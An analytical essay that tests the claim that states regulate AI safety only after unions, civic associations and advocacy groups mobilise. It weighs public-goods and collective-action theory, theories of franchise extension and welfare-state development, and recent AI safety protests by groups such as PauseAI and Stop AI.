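# Must Unions and Civic Groups Mobilise Before States Regulate AI Safety?

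## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Some campaigners and writers on technology policy believe that states will not protect the public from dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) until independent unions, civic associations and safety-advocacy groups organise and press them to. This is a claim about what causes governments to act. AI safety here means preventing accidents, misuse and other serious harm from AI systems, especially frontier AI, which refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

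Versions of the claim appear in quite different sources. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in a publication about AI policy, suggests that winning over many more ordinary people "may be the only way" for safety advocates to achieve their aims. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, interviewed for the article, thinks the cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with constituencies that have power of their own. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* also calls for a movement, and describes the contest as "a fight about power, not progress". Reis (2025) suggests in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states might not constrain powerful corporations because they often have an incentive to rely on them. Most of these writers hedge, as the "may" in Transformer's article shows.

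### Why people call AI safety a public good

The argument usually starts from the economic concept of a public good, which is something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the standard example. Ocean fish don't qualify because every catch leaves fewer fish, even though nobody can easily keep other boats out. A satellite network doesn't qualify either, because the operator can lock people out, even though an extra user leaves no less for the others.

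At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, leading AI scientists from China and the West declared it necessary to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues examined how well that term fits in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Its core meaning fits well, because if a developer prevents its system from causing a catastrophe, everybody benefits, including its rivals and people who have never used the product. The developer bears the cost and cannot charge for most of the benefit, so it will probably invest less in safety than the public would want.

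The label is a much poorer fit for the means of making AI safe. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are all scarce, and their owners can withhold them. A firm can keep a testing tool secret. Some safety research also makes systems more capable, which gives a state a reason to keep the results from its competitors.

The label also leaves open who benefits. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a collective good exists only relative to some group. His example was a parade, which is free to people who live in tall buildings along the route but requires a ticket for people in the stands. Many AI protections are similar. A contract clause that restricts a film studio's use of AI protects only the writers under that contract, and a national law on which systems a hospital may use protects that country's patients. These protections are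 public goods within one workforce or one country. This matters politically because the beneficiaries are fewer, can find each other more easily and may already have a union.

Protection against a worldwide catastrophe, by contrast, covers everyone, but unsafe development in any one country can undo it. Even so, the public may not have to demand it. Blomquist and colleagues note that a state with enough resources and enough at stake may find it worthwhile to supply a global public good by itself, whatever others do.

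### The free-rider problem

Regulation is the obvious remedy when firms supply too little safety, but a campaign for regulation is also a public good, and people can benefit from it without joining.

Suppose a proposed safety rule would be worth 10 dollars to each of a million people and would cost one AI firm 5 million dollars. The total gain is 10 million dollars, twice the firm's loss. The firm still has a strong reason to fight the rule, because a 1 million dollar lobbying campaign pays for itself if it cuts the rule's chances by more than 20 percentage points. A campaign group asks one of the million people for 5 dollars. If the rule passes, she gets her 10 dollars whether or not she gave. The donation makes financial sense only if it raises the rule's chances by more than 50 percentage points, but its effect will be close to zero. Everyone else can make the same calculation, so the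 group raises no money. If each person had given 6 dollars, the group would have had 6 million dollars to spend against the firm, and each person would still have been 4 dollars ahead if the rule passed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players: each does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone holds back than if everyone contributes. Group size makes the problem severe. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, calculates that in a group of a million identical members, a member who acts alone gets only one millionth of the resulting benefit. A dollar of effort must therefore bring the group a million dollars for that member to break even.

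Olson saw two ways for a group to get its members to contribute. The group can be small enough for members to notice and bargain with each other, which is why a handful of large firms can easily lobby together. Or the organisation can reward only those who contribute, as professional associations do with insurance and journals, or punish those who don't, as unions have done with closed shops and picket lines. Groups that can do neither tend to stay silent, and Olson included consumers, taxpayers and people with an interest in peace among them. People who might one day suffer from an AI accident seem to belong in this group too.

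This reasoning both supports and undermines the claim about AI. Lawmakers will hear from the firm and not from the million people, so somebody has to organise them. But the same reasoning predicts that nobody will. If both points were strictly true, laws that put heavy costs on a few firms to benefit a scattered public would hardly exist.

James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or dispersed. In *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Gustavsson (1980) thought this scheme most fruitful for studying changes in policy. When the costs are concentrated and the benefits dispersed, the result is "entrepreneurial politics", in which an official, a legislator or a campaigner takes up the cause of people who have not organised. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives the closing of loopholes as an example. Much of the disagreement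 about AI is about whether such entrepreneurs can win without a movement behind them.

Olson's argument may also be too pessimistic when applied to AI. He conceded in a footnote that if the benefit is large enough, even a minuscule increase in its probability could repay a contribution. Someone who values her life at 10 million dollars, and who thinks a 5-dollar donation cuts her risk of death by one in a million, gets 10 dollars' worth of safety for 5. Few people reason that way, and Olson doubted that it best explained movements with very large hopes. He also thought his theory was less useful for churches, charities and ideological causes than for economic groups. In addition, some AI-related harms are local, so the affected group is smaller and each member has more at stake. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site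 where many people concerned about AI risk write), counts more than 800 American community groups organising against data centres.

### Who counts as mobilised, and what counts as regulation

Mobilisation means people acting together through organisations to press a government or company, by strikes, protest, lobbying, litigation or votes. Engineers who refuse a project together through a union or staff association have mobilised, but an engineer who resigns in disgust has not. Reis treats AI workers as individual agents of change, which may well be right but is a separate idea.

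An organisation is independent if neither the state nor the industry it wants regulated controls its money, leaders and aims. A union directed by a ruling party is not independent. Groups funded by companies are harder to classify. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the AI developer Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, a group that opposes a pro-industry campaign fund. Such a group may press for real rules, but its success would be poor evidence of what independent organisations can do.

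Unions represent workers and can strike or bargain over how an employer uses AI. Civic associations, such as those of residents, parents, consumers or worshippers, usually take up AI alongside other issues. Safety-advocacy groups exist mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. PauseAI, for example, holds street protests, and ControlAI lobbies legislators. So far these organisations hardly form one movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, communities that oppose a data centre and researchers who write about superhuman AI. Another 2026 forum post, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, acknowledges that the safety field itself may not have tried very hard to reach the wider public.

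The test needs a minimum size for mobilisation. Almost every law has some small group asking for it, so the claim would be almost impossible to disprove if any group counted. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public. That is closer to an insider strategy, which works through experts, officials and private persuasion. Mass organisation should mean having enough members or supporters to make a government lose votes or a company lose working days.

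Regulation also needs sorting, because governments do very different things under that name. There are three levels:

1. Advice and voluntary commitments.
2. Binding duties to disclose, test or be audited. A California law of 2025 that makes frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks belongs here.
3. Binding limits on what may be built or released, such as a licence that a regulator can refuse.

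The answer may differ between voluntary commitments and binding rules. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions with data up to September 2025. It found that 126 governments had made a commitment to responsible AI, a wider subject than safety. Binding rules were much rarer. Where a national framework covered a topic, a binding instrument addressed it in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. The European Union's AI Act alone accounted for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries had gained since the index's first edition. Only 39 governments protected workers. Mass movements about AI are unlikely to have come first in anywhere near 126 countries, so the claim already looks very weak for voluntary commitments, but it remains open for binding duties and limits.

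### Three versions of the claim

The strict claim is that no state will regulate AI safety unless independent organisations mobilise first. A single regulation won without a movement would refute it. Failed movements are consistent with the claim, because it doesn't say that mobilisation is enough to win regulation. The usual example of failure is gun control in the United States, where the marches after the 2018 Parkland school shooting did not win the federal ban on assault weapons that the marchers demanded. That shows mobilisation is not sufficient, but leaves open whether any other route would have worked.

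Older technologies can only test the strict claim indirectly, because a law on cars or reactors is not an AI law. If such a law passed without a movement, it refutes the general rule behind the claim, that governments never act against a concentrated industry for a scattered public unless a movement makes them. A defender can reply that AI is different, perhaps because states want the technology so badly for themselves, but must then argue for that difference. A government might also act because it fears a movement that has not formed yet, as theories of elite concession suggest. It seems fair to allow this explanation where records show that officials had that fear. If the fear could be assumed without records, no case could ever count against the strict claim.

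**The durability claim** is that states may regulate without mobilisation, but such rules will be weak or will not last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a similar argument, that a visible harm starts regulation and an organised public sustains it. Its main example is Britain's Online Safety Act, which Parliament kept despite a repeal petition with over half a million signatures. The post attributes the Act's survival to cross-party public support for child safety. The example therefore shows that a popular law survived, but it does not show that organisations saved it.

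One strong rule that lasted without organised defenders would disprove the durability claim if it is taken literally. It seems more reasonable to read the claim as a tendency, which would take several such rules to disprove. AI laws are too new to show whether the claim is true, so most of the evidence has to come from rules on older hazards.

**The contribution claim** is that mobilisation makes regulation more likely or stronger, but that other causes can too. No single case can refute this. The evidence would count against it if comparable hazards got equally strong rules with and without movements, or if movements tended to set regulation back. Anton Leicht, a commentator whom Transformer interviewed, worries that a badly run popular movement could set regulation back by ruining the safety field's expert credibility and the vague public support that now exists for regulation.

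The same events can disprove one version of the claim and support the others. If officials quietly pass a testing law and a union federation later saves it from repeal, the strict version is false, but the other two become more plausible.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each historical case, whether it concerns factory machines or nuclear reactors.

1. **Was the harm visible?** People recruit more easily against a harm they can see, but officials also find it easier to act alone. Either way, a law on a visible hazard is weak evidence about a hidden one, such as the loss of control over a future AI system.

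2. **Did mass organisation precede the law?** Dates matter here, and advocates sometimes get them wrong. Waging Nonviolence (2025) published an account in which the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, after a false facial recognition match, became a rallying point for activists who forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020.

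3. **Was there a disaster?** A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster or scandal that puts a hazard on the political agenda. The Three Mile Island reactor accident, which Blomquist and colleagues credit with driving safety improvements in the United States, is one. This differs from visibility, since a lung disease can kill workers in plain sight for decades without a single day that makes the news.

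4. **Did part of the industry want the rule?** Return to the rule that costs one firm 5 million dollars. If it also brings a rival 6 million dollars in new business, the rule has a rich backer before any citizen has paid a subscription.

5. **Did the rule last?** A rule has lasted if it remained in force, and inspectors or courts still applied it, after the industry tried to weaken it or the government changed hands.

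The answer to several of these questions will often be yes, which makes it difficult to tell which cause led to regulation. The most useful cases are therefore those with some causes but not others, such as a disaster without a movement, or a movement without allies in industry. Laws that passed are enough to test the strict claim, because a single law passed without prior mobilisation would refute it. Testing the contribution claim also requires studying movements that lost and hazards that nobody regulated, which are much less well documented.

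## Why organised pressure may be needed: theories of political development

Several theories of political development try to explain why people with power give up something valuable to people without it. They mostly concern votes, wages and welfare, so each needs extra assumptions to predict anything about AI safety law.

### Why promises made under threat may not be enough

The most precise theory comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they asked why the rich men who controlled Western governments in the nineteenth century let poorer men vote. The decision was expensive. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, and the state took on pensions, health insurance and free schooling. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite feared revolution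 and gave up some power because the poor would have refused an offer of money alone. An elite that stayed in charge could have stopped paying once the danger had passed.

In a simplified version of their model, the elite receives 60 a year and the poor receive 40. In most years the poor are too scattered to revolt, but each year there is a chance q that they are organised enough to succeed, perhaps after a lost war or a slump. A revolt would destroy much of the economy. The poor would keep the remaining 55 a year for ever, and the elite would get nothing. Everyone values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. Revolt is therefore worth 550 to the poor, and carrying on as before is worth 400.

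The elite tries to buy off the poor. In a year of unrest it can transfer up to 20, which raises the poor's income to 60. The model caps transfers because people move their work out of the taxed economy if rates go too high. In quiet years the elite pays nothing, since nobody can force it to. If unrest never returned, this offer would be worth 60 now and 40 a year afterwards, or 420 in total. But unrest may return, so each later year brings an average transfer of 20q. A yearly payment that starts next year is worth nine times its amount, so these transfers add 180q.

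Repeated concessions are therefore worth 420 + 180q, which matches the 550 from a revolt only if q is at least about 0.72. If the poor are organised only every second year, concessions are worth 510, and the poor will revolt unless the elite hands over power for good. Once the poor have the vote, they are the majority and will set the transfer at 20 every year, whether or not anybody is rioting. That gives them 60 a year, worth 600. The elite keeps 40 a year, whereas a revolt would leave it with nothing.

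It follows that the better organised the poor are, the less likely they are to get the vote, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call paradoxical. An elite that faces unrest nearly every year will keep paying the poor, and the poor know it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state from Chancellor Bismarck but no government answerable to voters until 1919. Britain and France, which had weaker labour movements, extended the vote earlier.

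The cut-off at 0.72 is less sharp than it looks, and Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the proposition that contains it in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. Suppose that unrest comes every second year and the poor expect to win the vote at the next outbreak. A transfer now and the vote later are together worth about 584 to them, more than a revolt, so the elite can delay reform once more. It can't do so every time, because the poor would stop believing that reform was coming. In such a case, each outbreak has some chance of bringing the vote, and the first may well pass without it.

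### How well the threat model fits the evidence

Acemoglu and Robinson support the model with the history of four countries. Riots preceded the British reforms of 1832 and 1867. Sweden's conservatives gave way in November 1918, after labour protests at home and revolutions in Russia and Germany convinced them that they might face a revolution too. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that elites extended the vote simply because they came to believe in equality. The writings of Rousseau and Paine had circulated across Europe for decades, so they do not easily explain why the British elite accepted reform so much earlier than the Swedish one.

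Russia offers a sharper test because a single reform treated hundreds of districts differently. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created elected assemblies that could raise taxes for local schools and health care. The law fixed the number of peasant seats in each district. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) compared those seats with records of peasant unrest between 1851 and 1863. Districts with more frequent unrest got fewer peasant seats, as the model predicts and most rival theories do not. To check that the unrest was the cause, they repeated the comparison using only the differences in unrest that came from the history of serfdom and from religious divisions, and found a similar result.

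However, the model's account of commitment doesn't seem to explain the pattern. If it did, fear of the peasants should have done more for schooling in districts without an assembly, where nothing else could make the elite pay. But Dower and colleagues found that the link between unrest and later schooling was more negative in those districts. They concluded that no existing model fits both results.

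It is also uncertain how often elites choose reform. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) reviews every transition to democracy since 1800 and finds that deliberate choice, whether from fear of revolution or another motive, may help to explain up to about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy but lost control through their own mistakes. The model may still be right about the cases it covers, but those are probably a minority.

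### What the model would mean for AI

The nearest equivalent of a yearly transfer in AI policy is a voluntary commitment. A company that promises more safety testing during a public outcry can do less of it a year later, when people have stopped paying attention. A law is harder to reverse, but the legislature that passed it can also repeal it. Extending the vote was different because it changed who would make later decisions. An AI reform that had the same effect might create a regulator with its own income and the power to refuse a licence, or give unions and citizens the right to sue developers.

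The model therefore supports the durability claim more directly than the strict claim. It gives a reason to expect concessions to fade along with the pressure that produced them, unless that pressure has also transferred some power to others. It also suggests that a movement that expects to shrink should ask for lasting institutions while its supporters are still protesting. A permanently strong movement can rely on promises because it can punish anyone who breaks them.

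The model needs several additions before it can predict AI safety law. In a democracy the public already has the vote, so the elite cannot offer it again. Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, distinguishes the power that laws give people from the power they have in practice. Practical power depends on who has resources, and on whether people are organised and can sway legislators or threaten disruption. Voters may therefore have full legal control over AI policy but very little influence on it in practice.

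The threat also has to be large enough to win a concession. In the model, the poor can take over the whole economy. Opponents of unsafe AI can strike, vote a government out or block a data centre. These actions harm a government much less than a revolution would, so opponents should expect a smaller concession.

Acemoglu and Robinson also leave out the free-rider problem by assuming that revolutionaries can share the spoils among themselves and exclude anyone who stayed at home, which gives everybody a reason to join. A campaign for AI safety law usually has no such reward to withhold.

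How much the people granting a reform stand to lose also matters. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing attitudes, because it moved little money from the rich to the poor. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of suffrage worldwide, similarly links votes for poorer classes to revolutionary threats and votes for women to electoral considerations. The suffragettes did mobilise, and some planted bombs, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think they posed a serious threat of revolution. By the same reasoning, persuasion might be enough for an AI rule that burdens developers little, such as a duty to publish test results. Developers would lose far more from a limit on what they may build, and would presumably resist it as the rich resisted redistribution.

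### States and societies that grow stronger together

In the 2000 model, a single transfer of power settles the conflict. Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), describes a contest between state and society that never ends. It compares countries by how powerful the state is and how well society can organise to control it. If the state is much stronger than society, officials do as they please. If the state is much weaker, nobody enforces the law and people depend on clans, custom or armed groups. Liberty is possible only in a corridor between these extremes, where state and society are roughly equal in power.

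A country can drift out of the corridor on either side, so both state and society have to keep developing. The book calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The contest between state and society can make both more capable. In ancient Athens, one of the book's main examples, reformers strengthened government institutions and also gave citizens more control over them, including a vote to banish a politician who had become too powerful.

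The theory explains why some governments are both effective and answerable to the public, and why similar countries can diverge. Acemoglu cites the book's comparison of Costa Rica and Guatemala, which once belonged to the same kingdom. Guatemala developed much more repressive institutions after independence, partly because the two countries started with different farm sizes and indigenous populations.

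A public campaign might force a government to hire experts to test new AI systems. The experts' published findings would then give the campaign better evidence to demand stricter tests. This cycle could plausibly make regulation last, which gives a second argument for the durability claim that does not depend on a threat of revolt.

Organised pressure only works if the campaign is about AI safety and the government can recruit people who understand the systems. The theory also deals mainly with a contest between state and society, and a large AI developer is neither. It may have more expertise than the regulator and more money than all the civic groups together. If the state wants the developer's technology for military or economic strength, as Reis suspects, it may side with the company. Society may then be unable to restrain both, even if it could restrain just the state.

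### Unions, the welfare state and the backlash against markets

The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi was more specific about which part of society has to organise. His book *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983) is a founding work of power resources theory, in which a power resource is anything that allows one group to reward or punish another. Owners of capital hold such resources in concentrated form, and a few of them can move an investment abroad without anyone else's agreement. A single worker has little to bargain with, but unions and left-wing parties can turn workers' numbers into power. Once their parties govern, workers can win through legislation what they previously had to strike for. Korpi pointed to Sweden, where strikes became rare after the Social Democrats established themselves in government in the 1930s.

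Gøsta Esping-Andersen, a Danish sociologist, extended the argument in *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990). He measured how far pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefits allowed people in 18 rich countries to live without depending on the market. The Scandinavian countries, which had strong labour movements, scored highest and the United States near the bottom. But he did not think union strength fully explained the difference. Scandinavian workers had needed an alliance with farmers to win power, and conservative governments on the European continent had also built large welfare schemes, partly to keep workers loyal to the state.

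This theory helps to explain why wages and benefits differ so much between equally rich countries. It is less useful for predicting which issues unions will fight over. A union whose members expect software to replace them will probably ask for job protection before it asks for tests of catastrophic risk. Construction workers may welcome a data centre that their neighbours oppose. Applying power resources theory to AI safety law requires assuming that union leaders treat AI safety as a priority and that their members will accept a smaller pay rise to pursue it. It also requires assuming that unions stay strong, although automation may reduce their bargaining power.

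The assumptions are easiest to believe when the danger arises at work. Nurses who have to follow a faulty diagnostic system risk harming their patients and being blamed for it, and they already have a union that can object. The union's ordinary work therefore overlaps with public safety. The theory is much weaker for dangers that no workforce encounters before everyone else.

The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought the demand for protection came from well beyond the labour movement. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that nineteenth-century governments had deliberately created markets in labour, land and money, which no one produces for sale. The results were so destructive that people defended themselves with factory laws, unions, tariffs and central banks. He called the spread of markets and the reaction against it the double movement.

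This gives some support to people who expect a backlash against AI. The hundreds of American groups that oppose data centres might be the beginning of one. But Polanyi's history fits the strict claim poorly. Landowners and officials also promoted protective laws, and governments with opposing ideologies passed similar ones within a few decades of each other. He took this as evidence that markets had damaged interests shared by many classes. If he was right, a state might restrain AI without any particular movement leading the demand, because the damage had become intolerable to nearly everyone.

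A backlash may also produce something other than safety rules. Polanyi saw fascism as one response to the failures of the market economy. A reaction against AI could end in local bans on data centres or tariffs on foreign software, while leaving developers free to release whatever they liked. To predict safety law from Polanyi's theory, one would also need to explain who will lead the reaction and why they will choose testing or licensing.

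### Large coalitions and public goods

Selectorate theory offers another account, in which citizens can get public goods without threatening anybody. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. To keep that support, a leader can hand out private rewards to the coalition or pay for public goods.

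Suppose a leader has 1 billion dollars to spend. If 1,000 generals and party officials keep him in office, he can give each of them a million dollars, and no public service is likely to be worth that much to them. If he needs 10 million voters, he can give each of them only 100 dollars. A clean water system that costs the same billion and is worth 300 dollars to each voter is then a much better way to stay in office. This explains why leaders with large coalitions tend to provide more public goods, even if they are no more generous than dictators.

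Taken at face value, the theory counts against the claim about AI. Democratic leaders already need millions of supporters, so the theory predicts that they will supply AI safety, as they do clean water, without waiting for a movement.

The weak point is probably that voters cannot easily see whether they are being protected. People notice when their tap water is dirty, but they cannot easily tell whether a developer has tested its latest system properly, and a disaster that regulation prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. A leader therefore gains few votes by providing this protection. Unions and civic groups may matter because they inform voters about a hidden danger and tell them which politicians have ignored it. A well-informed press or a respected scientific body might do this too, so this argument supports the contribution claim better than the strict one.

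### Reform without a threat of revolt

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) uses similar reasoning to explain the British reforms without relying on a threat of revolt. Suppose only 100 of a town's 1,000 residents can vote, and the council has 1,000 pounds to spend. A new drain would cost the full amount and be worth 12 pounds to each resident. Of the 100 voters, 60 always support the same party, so candidates compete for the other 40 by promising them 25 pounds each. Those 40 prefer the cash, so the council doesn't build the drain.

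Now suppose that all 1,000 residents can vote and that 400 of them are open to persuasion. The same money comes to only 2.50 pounds for each of the 400, so a candidate does better by promising the drain. The 60 loyal voters in the old electorate, who used to get nothing, now each get a benefit worth 12 pounds. They were a majority of that electorate, so they had good reason to extend the vote, even if the other 900 residents had never demanded anything.

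The model requires public goods to become more valuable, and Lizzeri and Persico think the growth of British cities made them so. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and an official report of 1838 warned that epidemics from the poor east end of London also killed people in the west. Local government, which paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads, grew from 17% of public spending in 1790 to 41% in 1890. Spending on poor relief fell from a peak of 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the later decades. One would not expect this if the poor had extracted the vote to take money from the rich.

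The poor may still have gained in less direct ways. After the reform of 1867, Parliament legalised strikes, which probably raised wages, and direct taxes rose after 1870. Przeworski cites a study of twelve European countries in which wider suffrage had no effect on the size of government, but this doesn't show whether the composition of spending changed.

Historians also disagree about how frightened the British elite was. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who took up reform in 1830, as saying that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread Grey, who used "revolution" to mean a drastic change to the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, and hoped that a modest reform would make it unnecessary. Osborne also points out that they combined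 two remarks from different occasions.

Votes in parliament are better evidence than the prime minister's statements. The first reform bill survived a crucial vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared members from places with different amounts of rioting, petitioning and peaceful protest. Petitions and peaceful agitation influenced votes more than riots did. Riots in towns had some influence, while those in the countryside had none. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. Aidt and Franck estimate that the bill would have failed without these influences. Their earlier study of the general election that followed found that violence played a larger role there, with constituencies close to rural riots much more likely to elect a supporter of reform.

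The British reform therefore had more than one cause. Organised people helped to pass the bill, mostly by peaceful means, and so did politicians with something to gain. Lizzeri and Persico accept this. They describe their account as complementary to explanations based on the threat of revolution, and claim only that the threat is not necessary to explain the reform.

That is enough to challenge the strict claim about AI. Politicians and company directors could not escape a worldwide AI catastrophe any more than rich Londoners could escape cholera, so they might regulate for their own protection. They have less reason to act on harms that mainly affect other people, such as software that wrongly rejects applicants for low-paid jobs, so organised pressure may matter much more there. Even a shared danger gives the people in charge a reason to act only if they believe in it. Cholera had already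 killed thousands when parliament passed the reform of 1832, whereas a government that regulates to prevent an AI catastrophe must act on a forecast.

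## The case for an AI safety movement and the evidence that protest moves policy

Many campaigners think that governments will act on a forecast of AI catastrophe only when voters insist, and that most voters already agree with them. Transformer cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

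### Turning opinion into pressure

The industry campaigns against regulation and is much better organised than the safety movement. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by AI investors and executives, claims to have raised $140 million to help candidates who favour the industry. In Britain, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one.

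PauseAI, the best-known protest group, believes this imbalance explains why politicians who accept the case for regulation still do nothing. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and his colleague Matilda da Rui make the argument in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it. Acting on it would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting. None of her constituents has ever written to her about AI, so she goes back to the subjects they do write about. If hundreds of them had written over the previous six months, the same briefing would have given her something she could defend to her colleagues.

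Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares a politician deciding whether to speak up about AI to a fund manager. A manager who loses money when the whole market falls can blame the market and keep his clients, but one who bets against the market and loses takes the blame alone. Speaking up about AI carries a similar risk while few others do it, and a visible movement reduces that risk.

At a conference that PauseAI held in Brussels in February 2026, a real politician responded much like the imaginary one. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, since asking for public support can also be a polite way to decline.

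The polls are also weaker evidence than they look. They measure what people agree with when asked, which may have little to do with how they vote. A 2025 Seismic Foundation survey, cited by Transformer, found existential risk at the bottom of every demographic group's list of AI concerns. A politician could reasonably conclude that she can ignore it without losing support.

Political scientists have also found that popularity alone rarely changes policy in the United States. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that average citizens' wishes had almost no effect after accounting for what rich people and organised interests wanted. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* treats this as a description of quiet politics, in which money wins because few people are watching, and predicts that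 votes will win once an issue attracts wide public attention. That may be right, but Gilens and Page also found that mass-membership groups had little or no independent influence, whereas business groups had a lot. Their study therefore supports the campaigners' view that popularity is not enough much more strongly than it supports their plan to mobilise unions and civic groups.

### Which version of the claim the advocates hold

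Amba Kak, who helps to run the AI Now Institute, comes closest to the strict claim that mobilisation must come first. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* reports her view that policy efforts will fail "unless power is built from below". Until then, her institute had concentrated on government policy.

Da Rui and Fournes make a narrower claim. They want a treaty that pauses development of the most advanced general-purpose AI, which belongs to the third level of regulation, binding limits on what may be built. They think a movement is probably decisive for getting that treaty. But they concede that governments agreed to an international moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, which counts against a general rule that states restrain a technology only when a movement makes them. They answer that companies and governments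 have far stronger reasons to continue with AI. This seems fair, because no large industry depended on cloning people.

They also don't think a movement would be enough, although they expect one to make a policy "durable after it passes". Of the five conditions they list for a pause, PauseAI hopes to supply three: a public mandate, political will in several powerful countries, and the ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action. Experts and policy organisations would have to supply the other two, elite consensus and a workable technical plan.

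Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, is more cautious. Its main report on the subject, *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), argues that movements "could be critical" in making companies and policymakers proceed carefully. It also criticises existing advocacy as slow, led by experts and cut off from the wider public.

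The insider strategy has had successes, as Transformer acknowledges. Safety advocates inside regulatory bodies championed testing and transparency requirements that went into the European Union's AI Act, and President Biden's 2023 executive order included transparency rules. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken parts of the Act. Advocates of a movement take these reversals as evidence that rules need organised defenders, but the evidence is weak because a new president can cancel an executive order whoever asked for it. A fair test would need a similar AI rule that had a movement behind it.

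Some people who worry about AI do not want a movement. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that safety advocates would be unable to control one.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the size of the protests

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat group. By mid-2026 it was organised in more than 15 countries and had spent less than 600,000 dollars in total. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

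PauseAI has volunteers train other volunteers, who then recruit people they know. da Rui and Fournes base this partly on Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Applicants who dropped out believed in the cause no less than those who went, but those who went tended to have friends who were going and some experience of organising. This suggests a way around the free-rider problem, because volunteers may turn up when their friends expect them to, even if their presence will make no measurable difference to the law. It also suggests that a movement grows only as fast as its members can bring in people who trust them.

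Stop AI is more confrontational, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Other activists have tried hunger strikes. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told a podcast that so few people come to such protests because those who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

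AI safety protests have been small. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, which PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest up to then. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found that it attracted people well beyond those who follow AI policy closely. A march in San Francisco the following month, which Trazzi organised, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported only dozens at another march there in September.

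The protests had grown by 20 October, when opponents of AI development demonstrated in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. The organisers called it a walkout to "freeze AI", and their partners included the union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement (Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). In Boston, students walked out of classes and the president of the state teachers' union spoke. David Green, an organiser there, told Boston 25 News that polls already showed growing concern and that a grassroots effort now had to take that concern to politicians (*From classrooms to State House*, 2026).

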